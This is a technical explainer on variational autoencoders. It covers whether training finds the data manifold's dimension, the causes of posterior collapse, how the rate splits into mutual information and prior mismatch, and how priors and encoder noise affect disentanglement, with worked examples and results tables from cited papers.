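A model can find the right surface without finding the right distribution on it. As γ shrinks, the code length falls towards minus infinity regardless of how the model spreads probability over the surface, so training keeps improving the reconstructions but does little to improve the distribution. Dai and Wipf propose training a second, small VAE on the latents of the first. This improved the FID of generated images from 54.5 to 12.6 on MNIST, but only from 76.7 to 72.9 on CIFAR-10.

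The code length can fall without limit because the model treats pixels as continuous. A lossless code for whole-number pixels cannot have a negative length, so beyond some point a smaller γ saves nothing. The 2024 survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* notes that models with discrete decoders avoid this problem, and gives this as part of the reason they do better than VAEs with continuous decoders.

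### Does training find the right dimension?

Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, tested the claim about dimension on artificial data, where they knew the answer. They first used data on a flat subspace and a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. Even in this case, minimising the loss does not guarantee that the decoder generates data of the right dimension. A decoder that generates data with one dimension too many can also push the loss to minus infinity, as long as it reconstructs the real data.

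Gradient descent nevertheless finds the right subspace. Koehler and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the parts of the decoder that point outside the data's subspace shrink exponentially during training. Their proof uses a slightly simplified loss, in which the encoder's variance is always at its optimal value. In experiments with a 20-dimensional latent and data of 3, 6, 9 or 12 dimensions, the decoder had the correct dimension in every setting, but it still got the distribution wrong. In one example with six dimensions, the largest variance in the data was 16.4, and the trained model's was 7.85.

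The result often fails for curved surfaces. One artificial dataset consists of several independent, normally distributed numbers, a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of a weighted sum of them, and a row of zeros. The other consists of points on a sphere, also followed by zeros. Some of the results are below, where a latent coordinate is active if its encoder variance is near zero.

| Data | True dimension | Dimension of the space | Latent coordinates available | Active coordinates after training (average) |
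|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Sigmoid | 7 | 28 | 24 | 8 |
| Sphere | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Sphere | 6 | 14 | 13 | 7 |

The sphere is a slightly unfair test because Dai and Wipf assume that the surface can be flattened smoothly onto ordinary r-dimensional space, which is impossible for a sphere. Any continuous encoder needs at least three coordinates to tell all the points of a two-dimensional sphere apart, so 3 is the best possible result in the fourth row. The 5 in the row below can't be explained this way.

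The sigmoid data do satisfy the assumption, and the VAE's networks could represent the true process exactly. In the third row, the model reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the points it generated formed a round cloud instead of an S-shaped curve. It had copied the extra number into a separate latent coordinate and had not learned that the other seven determine it.

Both papers can be right about the loss, because they ask different questions. Dai and Wipf compare how fast the code length falls, which an extra coordinate slows, while Koehler and colleagues ask only whether it keeps falling. With 28 dimensions, a model that uses 8 coordinates instead of 7 still gets 20/21 of the saving for any given γ, so there is little pressure in training to remove the extra one. When Koehler and colleagues stopped γ from falling below a fixed value, the model found the right dimension for the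 sigmoid data. For the spheres, it used one more coordinate than the true dimension in every setting, which is the fewest a continuous encoder can use.

Dai, Wenliang and Wipf (2021), in *On the Value of Infinite Gradients in Variational Autoencoder Models*, point out that putting a weight β on the rate changes the dominant term from d − r to d − βr. If β is larger than d/r, shrinking γ increases the loss, and the model no longer reconstructs the data accurately. They add that the right number of dimensions depends on the decoder. Given a finite training set and an arbitrarily complex decoder, one latent coordinate is always enough, because the decoder can memorise the examples and place them along a line.

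### Counting dimensions in real data

The true intrinsic dimension of real images is unknown, so a model's result can't be checked against it. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects published estimates for MNIST, which include a range of 7 to 13 and a single value of 9. It also cites an autoencoder that reconstructs the digits accurately from 5 numbers.

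Most recent methods start with more latent dimensions than they need and try to identify the ones that matter. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) trains a VAE with spare dimensions, measures how strongly the decoder's output responds to a small move in each latent direction, and counts the directions before the response drops by orders of magnitude. *PCAE* (2026) instead trains an autoencoder to order its latent coordinates by importance. On artificial data, it recovered the true dimension regardless of how many coordinates the latent had. On MNIST and CelebA, it reports separate estimates for 99 and 99.9 per cent thresholds, because some factors, such as lighting or pose, vary a lot and others barely at all.

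*ARD-VAE* (2025), which also identifies the relevant coordinates of an oversized VAE, uses the quality of generated images as a proxy for the unknown true dimension. In its comparison, the competing method MaskAAE kept too few coordinates on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A dataset may not even have a single true dimension. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) cites evidence that the dimension varies within a dataset, for example between image classes, and therefore compares which latent coordinates are active for images with the same label and with different labels.

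## Why do trained models often leave latents unused?

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained VAEs on English sentences, hoping the latent would capture properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic or style. Their decoder was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that predicts each word from the words before it. In all but very rare runs, the trained encoder output the prior for every sentence, so the rate was zero and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it can affect every latent coordinate or only some of them.

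Some collapse is harmless. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, distinguish five kinds and consider one desirable, in which a VAE switches off coordinates it doesn't need for accurate reconstruction. Researchers disagree about why models lose coordinates that could have carried something useful. Some blame the objective, while others blame the model or the way it trains.

### Counting unused coordinates

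The most common test counts a coordinate as active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. A coordinate at this threshold carries only about 0.005 nats. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) compared this test with an entropy-based one on 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1 per cent of coordinates.

Yet when Clapham and colleagues corrected for scale, they could still predict properties of the data, including class labels, from some of the collapsed coordinates. The effect was strongest in models whose prior depends on a label. In an ordinary VAE of matching capacity, predictions from the collapsed coordinates were no better than chance.

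A coordinate can be both collapsed and predictive because its signal is tiny but not zero. In deeply collapsed coordinates, the encoder's mean varied by only about 0.006, while the noise that the VAE adds before decoding has a standard deviation near 1, which gives a rate of about 0.00002 nats. A probe that reads the mean without the noise can magnify the variation, but the decoder receives almost none of it.

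### The extra cost of an inexact encoder

Many researchers attribute collapse to optimisation difficulties, but Chen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful decoder should ignore the latent even if training finds the optimum. Their argument starts from the average length of a bits-back code, which is the sum of the data's entropy, the model's misfit to the data, and the encoder's divergence from the true posterior.

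A recurrent decoder with enough capacity can represent any distribution over sequences without z, so it can match the data distribution exactly. If it ignores z, the posterior equals the prior, so the encoder can match the posterior by outputting the prior, and the code is as short as possible. A model that uses z can equal this length only if its encoder also matches the posterior exactly, because any error makes the code longer.

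In the example with the letters a, b and c, the coin model with a deterministic encoder takes 2 bits per letter, while a model with an empty latent takes 1.5. Minimising code length therefore leads to a model that doesn't use the coin.

A weaker decoder can change the result. Suppose that without the latent, the decoder can only give the three letters equal probabilities. Encoding a letter then takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

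| Encoder's probabilities for b (z = 0, z = 1) | Code length with the coin | Shorter than the strong decoder alone (1.5 bits)? | Shorter than the weak decoder alone (1.585 bits)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 bits | equal | yes |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.515 | no | yes |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.766 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 2 | no | no |

Using the coin shortens the code only if the better fit saves more than the encoder's error adds. More generally, the decoder models whatever it can by itself, and only the remainder goes into z. Chen and colleagues call this information preference. Even a decoder that treats pixels independently will model any pixel that is unrelated to the others without using z. Such pixels are rare in images, which is why VAEs with simple decoders usually reconstruct images well.

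As this account predicts, the latent in the sentence models carried much more information when the decoder could not model the text well without it. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, a language model without a latent needed 100 nats per test sentence. The VAE needed 101, of which 2 were the rate, and Bowman and colleagues had to use special training measures to get even that rate. When they stopped the decoder from seeing the earlier words, the model needed 135 nats without a latent and 125 with one, including a rate of 15.

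However, an informative latent can also be optimal under this argument. A coin that records whether the letter is b has a deterministic posterior, so even a deterministic encoder is exact. Sending the coin takes 1 bit, and the letters a and c then need another bit, so the average is 1.5 bits, the same as with an empty latent. The conclusion that z will be empty therefore depends on encoders being inexact in practice. Chen and colleagues also say that information preference appears only when training optimises the bound well, so it can't explain a model that collapses while a shorter code is available.

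### Collapse with an exact encoder

Collapse still happens in one simple family of models where the encoder can be exact and the decoder is weak. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a VAE whose encoder and decoder means are linear functions. Its decoder is the same as in probabilistic PCA, which models data through their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

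A model can leave its latent unused when its decoder noise is too large, even if it only has to encode a single measurement x with mean 0 and variance λ. The latent z has a standard normal prior, and the decoder computes wz and adds noise of variance s², so the model gives x a variance of w² + s². The code is shortest when this variance equals λ, so the best weight satisfies w² = λ − s². If λ is smaller than s², the noise alone already spreads the model's predictions too widely. Using z would spread them further, so the best weight is zero.

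When the weight is not zero, the true posterior has variance s²/λ, and averaging its divergence from the prior gives a rate of

½ log(λ/s²) nats.

With s² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Variance of the data λ | Best w² | Posterior variance | Rate | Saving over an empty latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
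| 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 47.2 |

With many measurements, the same rule applies separately to each principal component, up to the number of latent coordinates. Encoding a component just above the threshold barely shortens the code, so a model can drop it with little loss.

The noise level therefore determines which directions the latent encodes. If training adjusts s² along with the weights, the best value is the average variance of the directions that the latent leaves out. Suppose the data have variances of 4, 0.7 and 0.3 in three directions and the latent has one coordinate. The best s² is 0.5, and the coordinate carries ½ log 8, or 1.04 nats, about the first direction. If s² were fixed at 5, the latent would encode none of the three directions.

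Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood, so training can get stuck only where exact maximum likelihood would too. Their encoder has independent coordinates, so it matches the posterior exactly only when the columns of the decoder's weight matrix are orthogonal. If they aren't, a small rotation of the latent raises the ELBO by improving the encoder's match without changing the likelihood.

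Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, give a seemingly different explanation, the prior's pull on the encoder's mean. They found the exact condition under which the best solution of a general linear model has all its weights at zero, and attribute this to the pull being too strong compared with the likelihood. The two explanations are compatible because the prior is part of the model's p(x), so exact maximum likelihood includes the same pull. The linear results rule out the variational approximation as the cause, but not the prior or the noise level.

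### Does the threshold hold for deep networks?

Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with two hidden layers in each network and 200 latent coordinates on MNIST digits. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of the images. In some runs they fixed the decoder's noise variance, and in others they set its starting value and let training adjust it. The negative ELBOs are in nats per training image.

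| Noise variance, fixed or at the start | Collapsed, noise fixed | Negative ELBO, noise fixed | Collapsed, noise learned | Negative ELBO, noise learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1,450 | 74% | 1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | 1,022 | 48% | 1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 3,697 | 29% | 1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 38,613 | 23% | 1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 504,259 | 27% | 1,039 |

When the noise was fixed, more noise meant more collapse, as the linear theory predicts. When the noise was learned, all the runs ended at a variance between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed coordinates still depended on the starting value. The linear theory does not predict this, and Lucas and colleagues suspect that local optima are the cause. The shortest code in the table came from a model with nearly half of its coordinates collapsed. The pattern was less regular on CelebA faces, where 2.5 per cent of the coordinates collapsed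 at a fixed variance of 1 and 33 per cent at a fixed variance of 0.1.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold to Gaussian VAEs with nonlinear networks. If the decoder's noise variance is greater than the largest variance of the data in any direction, no small change to a fully collapsed model improves the ELBO, so the collapsed state is stable. Below that value, a small linear response to z improves the ELBO.

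They compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing at a definite temperature. The comparison fits the formula, since the rate ½ log(λ/s²) falls continuously to zero as s² approaches λ and then stays there, with a sharp bend at the threshold.

In their first test, Li and colleagues trained VAEs with four latent coordinates on eight-dimensional data whose largest variance was 1. As predicted, the rate reached zero when the noise variance reached 1. The rates were also close below that threshold: at a noise variance of 0.5, the linear formula, summed over the four largest variances, gives 1.09 nats, and the curve fitted to the trained models gives 1.11. This is a favourable case, because the data were Gaussian and a linear model describes them perfectly. On CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 grey pixels, collapse also began near the predicted value, a noise variance of about 23.8.

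Weighting the rate by β has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by β, so a large β can also cause complete collapse. This happened near the predicted β of 22 in a convolutional VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) analysed a minimal VAE and found that beyond a certain β it collapses regardless of the size of the dataset.

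### When the latent makes no difference to the data

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, trace the problem to the model and the data together. They call a latent non-identifiable if, at the fitted parameters, every value of z gives the observed data the same probability. They prove that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when the latent is non-identifiable. The proof uses only Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to p(z) p(x|z), so it equals the prior exactly when p(x|z) does not depend on z.

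One example is a VAE with a latent z that takes one of two values and a decoder flexible enough to produce any distribution from either value. The data come from two well-separated clusters. One best fit assigns each cluster to its own value of z. In another, both values of z generate the whole dataset. Both fits have the same likelihood, but in the second, z carries no information about the data.

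Wang and colleagues showed that collapse can happen without approximate inference by fitting probabilistic PCA with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the true posterior. As they raised the decoder's noise, the probability of the data depended less on z and the posterior moved closer to the prior. At a noise standard deviation of 1.5, the posterior had collapsed.

The theorem restates collapse in terms of the decoder, so it does not explain why training reaches parameters at which z makes no difference. In its exact form, it also misses most practical cases, in which the latent has a small effect rather than none. For example, a linear decoder with weight 0.001 and noise variance 1 gives every z a different distribution, so the latent is identifiable even though it carries only half a millionth of a nat. Wang and colleagues treat such cases as nearly non-identifiable. They also acknowledge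 that an encoder can collapse when the true posterior has not, which their theorem does not cover.

*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) therefore defines the two kinds of collapse separately. It argues that a VAE must avoid both, because the encoder and decoder depend on each other during training and a collapse in either keeps the other from learning properly. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) is closer to the view of Wang and colleagues. It connects collapse to an old problem in factor analysis, where the data do not fully determine the values of the hidden factors. It proposes the name "latent variable collapse" because the problem exists even when the posterior is easy to compute, and it predicts that the risk grows with each additional layer of latents.

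### Encoders that lag behind

Bowman and colleagues attributed their results to the start of training, when the encoder's samples are mostly noise. An LSTM is sensitive to small disturbances, so the decoder learns to ignore z and to predict words from earlier words, which is easier. After that, almost no gradient passes between decoder and encoder, and the rate stays at zero.

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) observed this process directly in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. They generated 20,000 short sequences from a known latent process and trained a VAE with a single latent number, for which they could compute the true posterior. During training, they compared the mean of the true posterior with the mean that the encoder output for 500 sequences.

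At the start of training, the means of the true posterior and the encoder's means were near zero for every sequence. The true posterior's means then spread out, so the decoder had begun to use z, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Later the true posterior's means returned to zero as well, and the model had collapsed.

A model that has begun to use its latent z can go back to ignoring it because the ELBO penalizes the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. Training can reduce this divergence by improving the encoder or by changing the decoder until its posterior equals the prior again. While the encoder lags behind the true posterior, changing the decoder reduces the divergence faster, and the gain in log p(x) from using z is too small to prevent this.

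He et al. tested the explanation by changing only the training schedule, keeping the objective and the networks the same. Early in training, they updated the encoder until it nearly stopped improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They returned to ordinary training when the mutual information between x and z stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. The points for the 500 sequences then settled where the two means agree, away from zero. On Yelp reviews, the final rate was 1.1 nats with 10 encoder updates per decoder update, 3.6 with 30 and 4.2 with 50, each measured in a single run.

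When the weight on the KL term is annealed from near zero to 1, an early jump in that term may not mean that the model is storing information in z. Bowman and colleagues saw such a jump and interpreted it that way. On the Yelp data, He and colleagues saw the same early rise, but the mutual information remained small and the model later collapsed. The encoder's outputs had moved away from the prior without becoming much more informative. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) describes annealing as often effective but without a theoretical guarantee.

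*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) explains collapse in terms of gradients. The KL term pushes each encoder standard deviation σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ, which fades as σ approaches 1. If the reconstruction gradient fades faster, σ = 1 is the only stable value. In the idealised theory, a coordinate risks collapse when the ratio of the reconstruction gradient to the KL force falls below 1. On CIFAR-10, this ratio separated active from collapsed coordinates with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but the threshold was about 0.006. The ratio is therefore a good indicator of collapse, but the theory does not predict the threshold.

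### Bad solutions in deep networks

Dai, Wang and Wipf instead blame the difficulty of optimising deep networks. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL term, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. As the networks got deeper, the reconstruction error on the training images fell and then rose. They found the same trend with convolutional networks and with residual networks, whose shortcut connections make deep models easier to train. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so a higher training error means the optimisation got stuck.

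A VAE reconstructs even less well than a plain autoencoder built from the same networks. The best noise variance for a Gaussian decoder equals its average squared reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction keeps the noise high, and high noise makes the model stop using latent coordinates. Dai and colleagues prove that complete collapse becomes the better solution at a finite noise level. In their CelebA models, more of the encoder's standard deviations were near 1 as the networks got deeper. Annealing improved the reconstructions somewhat, but they were still worse than the plain autoencoder's.

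They also built a small example with two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one latent coordinate, z. The decoder is linear except that it sets small outputs to zero. The best solution reconstructs both points perfectly, yet the collapsed state is a local optimum, even when training can adjust the noise. When the weight on z is small, the decoder almost always sets its outputs to zero, so small steps away from collapse don't improve the objective.

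This example limits the phase-transition result. The data have a variance of 2 along the diagonal, and the noise variance in the collapsed state is 1, so the collapsed state should be unstable by the criterion of Li and colleagues. They describe their criterion as independent of the architecture, but their proof assumes that the decoder can make any small change, including a small linear response to z, which the decoder in this example cannot produce.

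### Was the empty latent the shortest code?

Comparing a collapsed model with one that uses its latent helps distinguish the explanations. If the collapsed model has the shorter code, the objective favours collapse, but if the other model does, training missed a better solution. He et al. made such comparisons on two text datasets and on the handwritten characters of Omniglot. They measured fit by estimating the average −log p(x) on test data, in nats, where lower is better.

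| Model | Yahoo: fit | Yahoo: rate | Yelp: fit | Yelp: rate | Omniglot: fit | Omniglot: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone, no latent | 328.0 | | 358.1 | | 89.73 | |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0 | 358.3 | 0 | 89.41 | 1.51 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 | 89.05 | 2.51 |
| Extra updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 | 89.11 | 2.36 |

On Yelp, the model that used its latent fit the data better than both the collapsed VAE and a language model without a latent, so the ordinary VAE had stopped at a poor solution. On Yahoo, extra encoder updates alone gave no better fit than the language model. All the differences are small, at most about 1 per cent of the total.

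The comparison is not quite a test of Chen and colleagues' argument, because the estimate of −log p(x) averages over 500 draws of z for each item, which removes much of the encoder's excess. The bits-back code length includes all of that excess, so a latent can improve the likelihood and still lengthen the code, which is why they expect the latent to be empty.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that encoder lag is only part of the problem. They trained models with nine-layer decoders on a sample of Fashion-MNIST. The ordinary VAE had 10 per cent of its latent coordinates active and an average test log-likelihood of −258.8. Extra encoder updates raised these figures to 40 per cent and −248.5. A model whose decoder gives every z a different distribution reached 100 per cent and −242.3. Since the ordinary VAE fitted the data worst, its collapse probably came from training rather than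 from several solutions fitting equally well. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data, although the networks differed and the likelihoods are for test images.

Elsewhere, models with an empty latent did score better on the objective, as in the MNIST runs of Alemi and colleagues and, by a small margin, on the Penn Treebank. Other models scored nearly the same despite using the latent to different degrees. Demisse reports two models with a powerful pixel-by-pixel decoder whose code lengths were 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, although one used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the latent as the other.

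Whether a change in training can help depends on why the latents are unused. Extra encoder updates cannot recover a direction whose variance is below a fixed noise level, because dropping that direction is already the best solution. Lowering the noise would recover it. But Dai, Wang and Wipf warn that forcing the noise to be small does not remove the problem in a deep network that reconstructs badly, because the reconstruction error is still high.

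## What does the choice of prior decide?

An encoder's rate depends on the prior. Most VAEs use an isotropic Gaussian prior, which is quick to sample from and lets a bits-back coder store each coordinate separately with the same code. However, this prior requires extra bits, and because it is symmetric, it does not determine which directions in the latent space are meaningful.

### Two parts of the rate

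The rate is the average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing by the aggregated posterior q(z) splits this into two terms:

log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)].

Averaged over the data and the encoder's latents, the first term on the right is the mutual information. The second doesn't involve x, so its average is a KL divergence between two distributions of z:

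R = I(x;z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

Hoffman and Johnson (2016) derived this form of the rate in *ELBO surgery*. The second part is the number of bits the sender wastes by using a code for z designed for the wrong distribution. The prior appears only in this part, so the aggregated posterior is the best prior for a given encoder.

The latent that copies the letter a, b or c always has 1.5 bits of mutual information with the letter, the entropy of the letters, but its rate depends on the prior and on how the encoder uses it.

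| Prior over z | Values the encoder uses | Average bits to send z | Average bits refunded | Rate | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values, equally likely | one per letter | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| Three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | one per letter | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Four values, equally likely | one per letter, the fourth never | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Four values, equally likely | one each for a and c, two for b | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

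The last two rows have the same prior. When the encoder picks at random between two values for b, the receiver recovers one bit from each b, which removes the waste. So an encoder can be fitted to a fixed prior, as well as the other way around.

A standard normal prior on a single number would work too. A quarter of its probability lies below −0.67 and a quarter above 0.67. If the encoder assigned the lowest quarter to a, the middle half to b and the highest quarter to c, and drew z from the prior restricted to that letter's range, the rate would be exactly 1.5 bits. But a VAE's encoder usually outputs whole bell curves. If it uses three narrow ones, centred on −1.39, 0 and 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the latent still identifies the letter almost perfectly, but the rate is 2.3 bits. About 0.8 of those bits are mismatch, because the prior reserves code space for the gaps between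 the curves. Wider curves would fill the gaps but overlap, so the decoder would sometimes confuse the letters.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both parts in VAEs trained on black-and-white MNIST digits. All figures are in nats per image.

| Latent coordinates | ELBO | Rate | Mutual information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
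| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With 20 coordinates, nearly half of the rate is mismatch. The mutual information here is between the latent and the identity of the training image, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of images, which is 11.0 nats for 60,000. The two larger models come close to that limit, so a latent almost always identifies the training image it came from. Ten times as many images would raise the limit by 2.3 nats, and part of what counts as mismatch here would then count as mutual information.

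If the data came from the model and the encoder were accurate, the aggregated posterior would match the prior. Hoffman and Johnson conclude that their networks had trouble producing a Gaussian aggregated posterior, and they suggest priors with several peaks, which the networks could match more easily. They warn against setting the prior equal to the aggregated posterior, because computing it takes a pass through the whole dataset, the model may overfit, and the designer can no longer use the prior to shape the latent. In the larger models above, such a prior would amount to a list of the training images.

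### What an isotropic Gaussian prior leaves open

An isotropic Gaussian assigns the same density to all points at the same distance from the origin. If we rotate every latent that a trained VAE's encoder produces, and make the decoder undo the rotation before generating, the decoder's output is unchanged and each rotated latent has the same density under the prior as before. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that neither the likelihood nor the ELBO changes, as long as the encoder can produce the rotated distributions.

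Rotation matters to anyone who wants to interpret individual coordinates. In one example, three coordinates describe the direction a face is turned, its skin brightness and its hair length. After a rotation, the first coordinate is 0.75 times the direction plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The rotated latent contains the same information and reconstructs the face equally well, but none of its coordinates has a simple meaning. The arbitrary rotation in the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian example is a case of the same symmetry.

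A prior without this symmetry doesn't solve the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor of the data changes only one coordinate. They prove that, for any prior with two or more independent continuous coordinates, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

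For a uniform prior on a square, such a function takes three steps:

1. convert each coordinate to a standard normal value with the same percentile;
2. rotate the pair by 45 degrees;
3. convert both values back to percentiles.

The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first original coordinate, from 0.9 to 0.5, moves the result to (0.5, 0.5), so both new coordinates change. The new pair is still uniformly distributed on the square. A decoder that first applies the inverse function generates exactly the same data as before.

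A learning method trained only on x therefore can't distinguish the two models, even with unlimited data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the data alone can't determine the right coordinates, so any success must come from assumptions built into the model that happen to suit the data. They leave open that the task is possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit.

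They then tested how well the usual assumptions work by training more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the VAE, six strengths of regularisation, seven datasets of mostly artificial images and 50 random seeds. All the variants change the ELBO in ways meant to encourage disentanglement, for example by penalising dependence between the coordinates of the aggregated posterior. Because the images came from known factors, they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

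On average, the choice of variant explained only 37 per cent of the differences in scores. Variant and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good setting.

They also could not identify the good runs without labels. The ELBO, reconstruction error and rate were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing settings on a dataset with known factors and reusing them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7 per cent of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed too.

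They also found that the penalties mostly worked on the latents drawn from the encoder, which became less correlated as the penalty grew. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation, and the correlations between the coordinates of the mean generally increased. Only one variant, which penalises correlations in the mean directly, kept them consistently low. A prior applies to the noisy latent, so even a perfect match to an independent prior doesn't make the coordinates of the mean independent.

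### Why VAEs still find principal components

VAEs sometimes learn coordinates that people can interpret, and Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the encoder rather than the prior. A standard encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. Rotating the latent generally makes the noise correlated across coordinates, which such an encoder cannot represent. The objective that VAEs actually optimise therefore lacks the rotational symmetry of the ideal objective.

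One example has two latent coordinates, x and y, and a linear decoder that outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The encoder adds noise with standard deviations σx and σy. This noise causes an average squared error of 50σx² + 3σy², where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared decoder weights on x and y. When the latents are precise, the rate depends on the noise only through the product of σx and σy. At a fixed rate, the error is therefore lowest when σy is about four times σx, since noise in x adds more to the error than the same amount of noise in y.

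After a rotation of 45 degrees, the two weights become 30.5 and 22.5, so both coordinates need nearly the same precision.

| Latent coordinates | Weights on the noise | Smallest error, relative to σxσy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Rotated by 5 degrees, so that the decoder's columns are orthogonal | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

The latent rotated by 45 degrees needs about 1.1 more bits to reconstruct as accurately as the original. For a linear decoder, the best rotation makes the columns of the weight matrix orthogonal, which gives the principal components, up to their order. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this result, in which small changes in different latent coordinates move the output in orthogonal directions. They assume that every coordinate is either very precise or switched off,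 which soon became true in their training runs.

In their experiments, they isolate the cause by letting the encoder output correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. The table lists average disentanglement scores, from 0 to 1, for β-VAEs with each kind of encoder and for a plain autoencoder.

| Data | Ordinary encoder | Encoder with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (images of simple shapes) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
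| A flat square placed in three dimensions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A curved square placed in six dimensions | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Scores varied a lot between runs, but the ordinary encoder's advantage disappeared on all three datasets when its noise could be correlated. Researchers had adopted uncorrelated noise mainly to simplify the calculations, which is why the title includes "by accident".

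The directions in which data vary most are not always the meaningful ones. If two factors contribute equally to the variation, their rotation is undetermined even with uncorrelated noise. Restricting the encoder to uncorrelated noise can also steer training towards a worse model. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives an example in which the true model's latents are correlated given the data. With an uncorrelated encoder, the true model's code is 0.532 nats longer than the ideal. The code is only 0.196 nats longer for a model that fits the data less well but has nearly uncorrelated posteriors, so training favours that model.

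In another of their examples, every model in a family fits the data perfectly. Because of the encoder, the ELBO selects the model whose posteriors are least correlated. That model's mutual information is neither the highest nor the lowest in the family, so the selection is not based on how informative the latent is.

### Learned priors

Training can adjust the prior along with the other parts of the model to reduce the mismatch. One such prior is the VampPrior, which Tomczak and Welling proposed in 2017 and which Alemi and colleagues used in their MNIST experiments. With K learned artificial inputs, u₁ to u_K, its formula is

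p(z) = (1/K) × [q(z|u₁) + … + q(z|u_K)].

The prior is made of the encoder's outputs, so it changes as the encoder changes. If the artificial inputs were the whole training set, the prior would equal the aggregated posterior. Using far fewer inputs gives an approximation that takes less compute and is less able to memorise the training data.

*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) compares several priors on test images. The figures are in nats per image.

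| Model | MNIST: rate | MNIST: distortion | MNIST: total | Omniglot: rate | Omniglot: distortion | Omniglot: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | 26.2 | 63.6 | 89.8 | 30.5 | 86.5 | 117.0 |
| VampPrior | 26.3 | 63.0 | 89.3 | 30.8 | 84.3 | 115.1 |
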